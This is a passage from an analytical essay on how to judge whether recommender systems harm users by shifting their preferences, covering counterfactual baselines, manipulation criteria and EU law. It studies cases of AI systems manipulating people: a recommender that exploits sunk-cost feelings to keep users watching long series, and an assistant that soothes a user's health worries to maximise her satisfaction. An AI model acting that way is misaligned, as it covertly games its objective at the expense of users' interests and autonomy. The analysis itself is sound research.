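An action can harm someone in one case but not in another with the same causal structure and utilities, because the default, the outcome used for comparison, is different. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, he doesn't harm Robin, who had no reason to expect them. If he keeps money that he might have left as a tip, many Americans would say that he harms the waiter, but he doesn't in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They count this flexibility as an advantage because people who disagree about a harm can see that they disagree about the default.

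For a recommender, the default depends on what a user may reasonably expect from a feed, and the mathematics doesn't determine that. She might be entitled to a feed that leaves her no worse off than a chronological one would, or only to one that doesn't deceive her.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default *action*. Beckers and colleagues object that someone who performs the default action can then never do harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the medicine surely harmed the patient, even though the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that this case should be compared with no treatment instead. Similarly, if a company runs an industry-standard recommender and chooses that as the default, the formula gives zero harm whatever has happened to its users.

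### If a rival would have done the same

In the outrage example, the user's chance of picking the clip was 0.45 with the recommender. Suppose that she would otherwise have joined a rival site, whose recommender would also have raised her chance to 0.45, and that without either site it would have been 0.22. Compared with what would really have happened, the first site did not shift her preferences, so on the simple account it did her no harm. This comparison is plausible. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) includes a competitor's recommender among the possible meanings of "the absence of a recommender".

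Philosophers call this pre-emption. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. It is still hard to deny that the heart attack harmed him.

Both formal accounts can give this answer by holding fixed what the rival actually did. The rival site never showed the user anything, so we compare her present state with her state in a world where she used neither site, and the shift is 0.45 − 0.22 = +0.23. Beckers and colleagues do this with a definition of causation that holds some facts fixed while changing the action. Richens and colleagues measure harm along only some causal paths, excluding the path through the rival.

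But holding the rival fixed isn't always right. Richens and colleagues compare two stories about Alice, Bob and Eve. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob before Eve, a better thief, can steal two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. Alice seems to harm Bob in the first story but not in the second, although both stories have the same causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that we have to decide whether we mean the action's direct harm or its total harm.

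A platform would naturally compare itself to the Alice who fires the shot. It might admit that its feed is rather angry but say that without it, the user would have gone to an extremist site and ended up at 0.70. Beckers and colleagues offer a way to answer this defence. They call a harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have turned out even worse, so the answer depends on which alternatives we include. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures Bob to avoid a worse crash. If the car could only steer or do nothing, it harmed him but not strictly. If it could also have alerted him, and he would then have avoided both the fence and the crash, it strictly harmed him. Likewise, the platform could have offered its own feed with less outrage. If that feed would also have kept the user away from the extremist site, the platform can't use the site to excuse the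 feed it chose.

The opposite risk is that a critic who may hold any fact fixed can find harm almost anywhere. Richens and colleagues raise this objection to Beckers and colleagues with the case of a drowning soldier. His officer doesn't try to rescue him, and an enemy sharpshooter kills him. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, the officer's decision counts as a harm.

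Experiments that pay people to leave a platform let them use rival platforms more instead. To measure the effect with use of rivals held fixed, researchers would also have to stop people from using rivals more than before.

### Condemning the method

One might try to avoid these comparisons by objecting to how a recommender changed someone, whatever the result. Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by four features. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. It has *intent* if we can understand its behaviour as planning to influence them, which describes how it works and doesn't imply that it has a mind. Its influence is *covert* to the extent that people don't know how it is trying to change them. The fourth feature is *harm*, which some definitions leave out.

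Suppose a recommender has learned to start people on very long video series because those who have spent ten hours on one feel they have to finish. We can object to this, and even test for it, without knowing what anyone would otherwise have wanted to watch. The test is to change how the system's influence works and check whether the system adapts. In a simulation, for instance, engineers could retrain the recommender on users whose decision to continue a series doesn't depend on the time they have already spent on it, then compare it with the original. If the retrained version no longer favours long series, the original was relying on users' feeling that they had to finish.

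So we can judge the process without a preference baseline, but this can only establish that the platform did something wrong. Manipulation can wrong a user even if it fails, just as a lie can wrong someone who never believes it. To show that the manipulation changed her preferences, we still need to compare them with what they would otherwise have been.

This approach also misses unintended shifts, such as the drift towards extremes under a myopic recommender. Some authors have proposed a broader rule that condemns all intentional influence, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this would also condemn a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, which must try to change its students to be useful.

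Covertness is also hard to apply. A user may know that a recommender chooses her videos but not what its designers trained it to maximise. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear which kind of ignorance should matter. They think influence a person knows about and accepts is persuasion, whereas Ashton and Franklin hold that a person can be manipulated while knowing it. Surveys may not help much, because asking people whether a system changed them can prompt them to say yes.

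### Measuring sleep instead of taste

Sleep is a better test of whether we can judge harm without relying on preferences. If a man sleeps five and a half hours a night because of his feed and would otherwise have slept seven, he loses an hour and a half whether the guitarist or the chess fan is the real him. The experiments that paid people to leave Facebook used a similar kind of measure, how people felt, and those who left felt somewhat better.

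This shows that not every verdict of harm depends on choosing reference preferences. But researchers still need a comparison condition. If the man also had a baby that year, he might have slept five and a half hours whichever feed he used. Richens and colleagues make this objection to accounts on which losing some basic good is itself a harm. Such an account would count the man's lost sleep as a harm without showing that the feed caused it.

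An absolute threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. If we say that sleeping less than six hours is bad for anyone, however long they would have slept otherwise, then someone who drops from nine hours to seven counts as unharmed. Richens and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner who is harmed when a thief takes half the jackpot, even though he is still rich.

Other measures of welfare also raise questions about preferences. People judge what they regret by their present preferences, so a contented conspiracy believer will report no regret. Someone who has learned to care about a famine may be more distressed but consider the change an improvement. An amateur astronomer might gladly give up an hour of sleep a night to watch the stars. To say that he is worse off overall, we have to weigh the lost sleep against the hobby, using his preferences or a theory of what is good for people.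 And if the guitarist sleeps as well as ever, measuring sleep won't help us judge whether the shift to chess was a harm.

### Asking users what they think of the change

As a simple alternative, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answers into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Questions about the future matter because, as Ashton and Franklin note, people can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to give it up. They add that a recommender may trap someone in preferences she doesn't want by keeping her from acquiring a taste she does want, a harm that a penalty on all shifts would not capture.

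Asking users both before and after a shift works well when their answers agree, as they would for the man who never wanted gambling videos and now hates them. If a user said at sign-up that she wanted to get into running, and a year later she is glad she did, it is hard to argue that the shift harmed her.

When the answers differ, we again have to choose between them. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 example, the woman asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more than reminders to eat well. She ends up eating badly and approving of it, although she might have been horrified if we had described this outcome to her at the start.

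Users also have trouble telling us what we most want to know, which is what they would have liked without the recommender. Someone who says "I'm glad the app got me into running" may have been about to take it up anyway because her sister was training for a marathon. Her approval is evidence that she likes running now, but we still need an experiment to find out whether the app contributed. In practice, platforms also have a financial interest in ignoring users who want to spend less time on them, and some wishes about one's own preferences may be ones that no platform ought to serve.

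### How European law chooses

Courts have to decide cases even while philosophers disagree, and the European Union has two rules that bear on recommenders. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, the techniques must thereby cause "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

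The test uses a narrower counterfactual than most studies of feeds do. The natural reading of "otherwise" is "without the technique", so we would compare the user with herself on the same platform, with the same recommender minus the technique, and not with someone on a chronological feed. The Act also treats significant harm as a separate condition, so a judge doesn't have to infer harm from a changed decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines list four conditions that must all hold, and use a fifth in their analysis.

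The Act is about decisions, so it fits slow changes of taste poorly. When a fake countdown timer rushes someone into a purchase, a court can examine that decision. But the woman in the outrage example made thousands of small choices over a year, and by the end she may have known exactly what she was clicking on and wanted it. Perhaps her ability to decide was never impaired on any single evening, even if the year as a whole changed what she wanted. Pre-emption could also cause trouble, because a platform might argue that a rival would have led her to the same decision, and the quoted words don't specify whether a court should hold the rival fixed.

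The ban has applied since February 2025. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published the same month, have one section on manipulation, deception and exploitation and another on enforcement by market surveillance authorities.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each of their recommenders that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict characteristics such as a person's interests or behaviour. This requirement applies without proof that the usual feed harmed or even changed anyone. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court applied the Act in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordering Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed directly and to preserve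 that choice.

This rule gives users an alternative feed without treating it as the standard for what their preferences should have been. A chronological feed can satisfy the rule, and so can a popularity ranking, which in the outrage example would have left the user at 0.48 instead of 0.45. The rule protects a user's future choice of feed, regardless of how the old feed has already changed her tastes.

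### Reporting a shift

Researchers who study a recommender can't avoid choosing comparisons, but they can make it hard to choose them to suit the result. Sharma and colleagues say that anyone who defines a causal measure for an audit has to specify the intervention, the outcome and the rule that turns the outcome into a number. A finding of harm also requires a standard for judging that number. This suggests a procedure with four steps:

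1. Before looking at any results, name the outcome, the comparison conditions and the reference preferences, and say whether rivals' behaviour is held fixed.
2. Report the shift against every comparison condition on the list.
3. Give bounds on how many people moved in each direction.
4. Call the shift harmful only if the defensible baselines agree, or if the report defends relying on one of them.

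To apply this to the outrage clip, suppose that the earlier figures are shares of a large group instead of one user's chances, so that 45% pick the clip after a year with the recommender. The researchers choose people's wishes at sign-up as the reference preferences, and a survey has found that nearly everyone wanted not to be drawn to outrage. Leaving sampling error aside, the report would contain this table:

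| Comparison condition | Average shift, in percentage points | Moved towards outrage | Moved away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slates | +15 | 15% to 45% | 0% to 30% |
| Chronological feed | +7 | 7% to 45% | 0% to 38% |
| Popularity ranking | −3 | 0% to 45% | 3% to 48% |
| No platform | +23 | 23% to 45% | 0% to 22% |

The averages differ in sign, so if all four conditions are defensible, the researchers can't call the overall shift harmful. If they excluded the popularity ranking in advance because it is also a recommender, they can rely on the other three averages, which have the same sign. They can then conclude that the recommender made people worse off on average by their own wishes at sign-up, with a shift of between 7 and 23 points. If they excluded the ranking only after seeing its average of −3, readers should give that conclusion much less weight.

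Researchers also need to justify their choice of reference preferences. If most users now say they are happy with their taste for outrage, researchers have to explain why the users' wishes at sign-up should prevail. They might be able to do this with evidence about how the taste developed, for example by showing that the recommender had learned to serve outrage clips late at night, when people were too tired to resist them.

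The bounds in the table are wide, but answers from the sign-up survey could narrow them. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) proves that dividing people into two well-chosen groups can give an upper bound as tight as the one obtained from using every recorded characteristic. To bound the share who moved towards outrage, we would estimate each kind of user's chance of picking the clip under each of the two feeds. One group would contain users whose two chances add up to less than 100%, and the other would contain everyone else. It is hard to estimate these chances well enough to sort people correctly.

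The procedure will miss some real harms. It gives no verdict when the list of baselines includes the popularity ranking, even though at least 7% of users like outrage more than they would have with a chronological feed, and nearly all of those users had asked not to be changed in this way. A company could exploit this by nominating a baseline that promotes so much outrage that its own feed looks mild, so someone outside the company should draw up the list. The procedure is also least able to detect the most thorough manipulation, because it leaves people pleased with the result.

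A report that reaches no verdict should therefore say that it has not established harm, not that the recommender is harmless. How many missed harms to accept depends on how the verdict will be used. A regulator that wants to fine a company should have a finding that holds under every reasonable baseline, or a strong argument for the baseline it used. Less burdensome measures can rest on weaker evidence. Carroll and colleagues think some precautions against manipulation are probably warranted already, although nobody can yet measure it reliably, and a rule requiring platforms to offer a second feed doesn't depend on any finding of harm.
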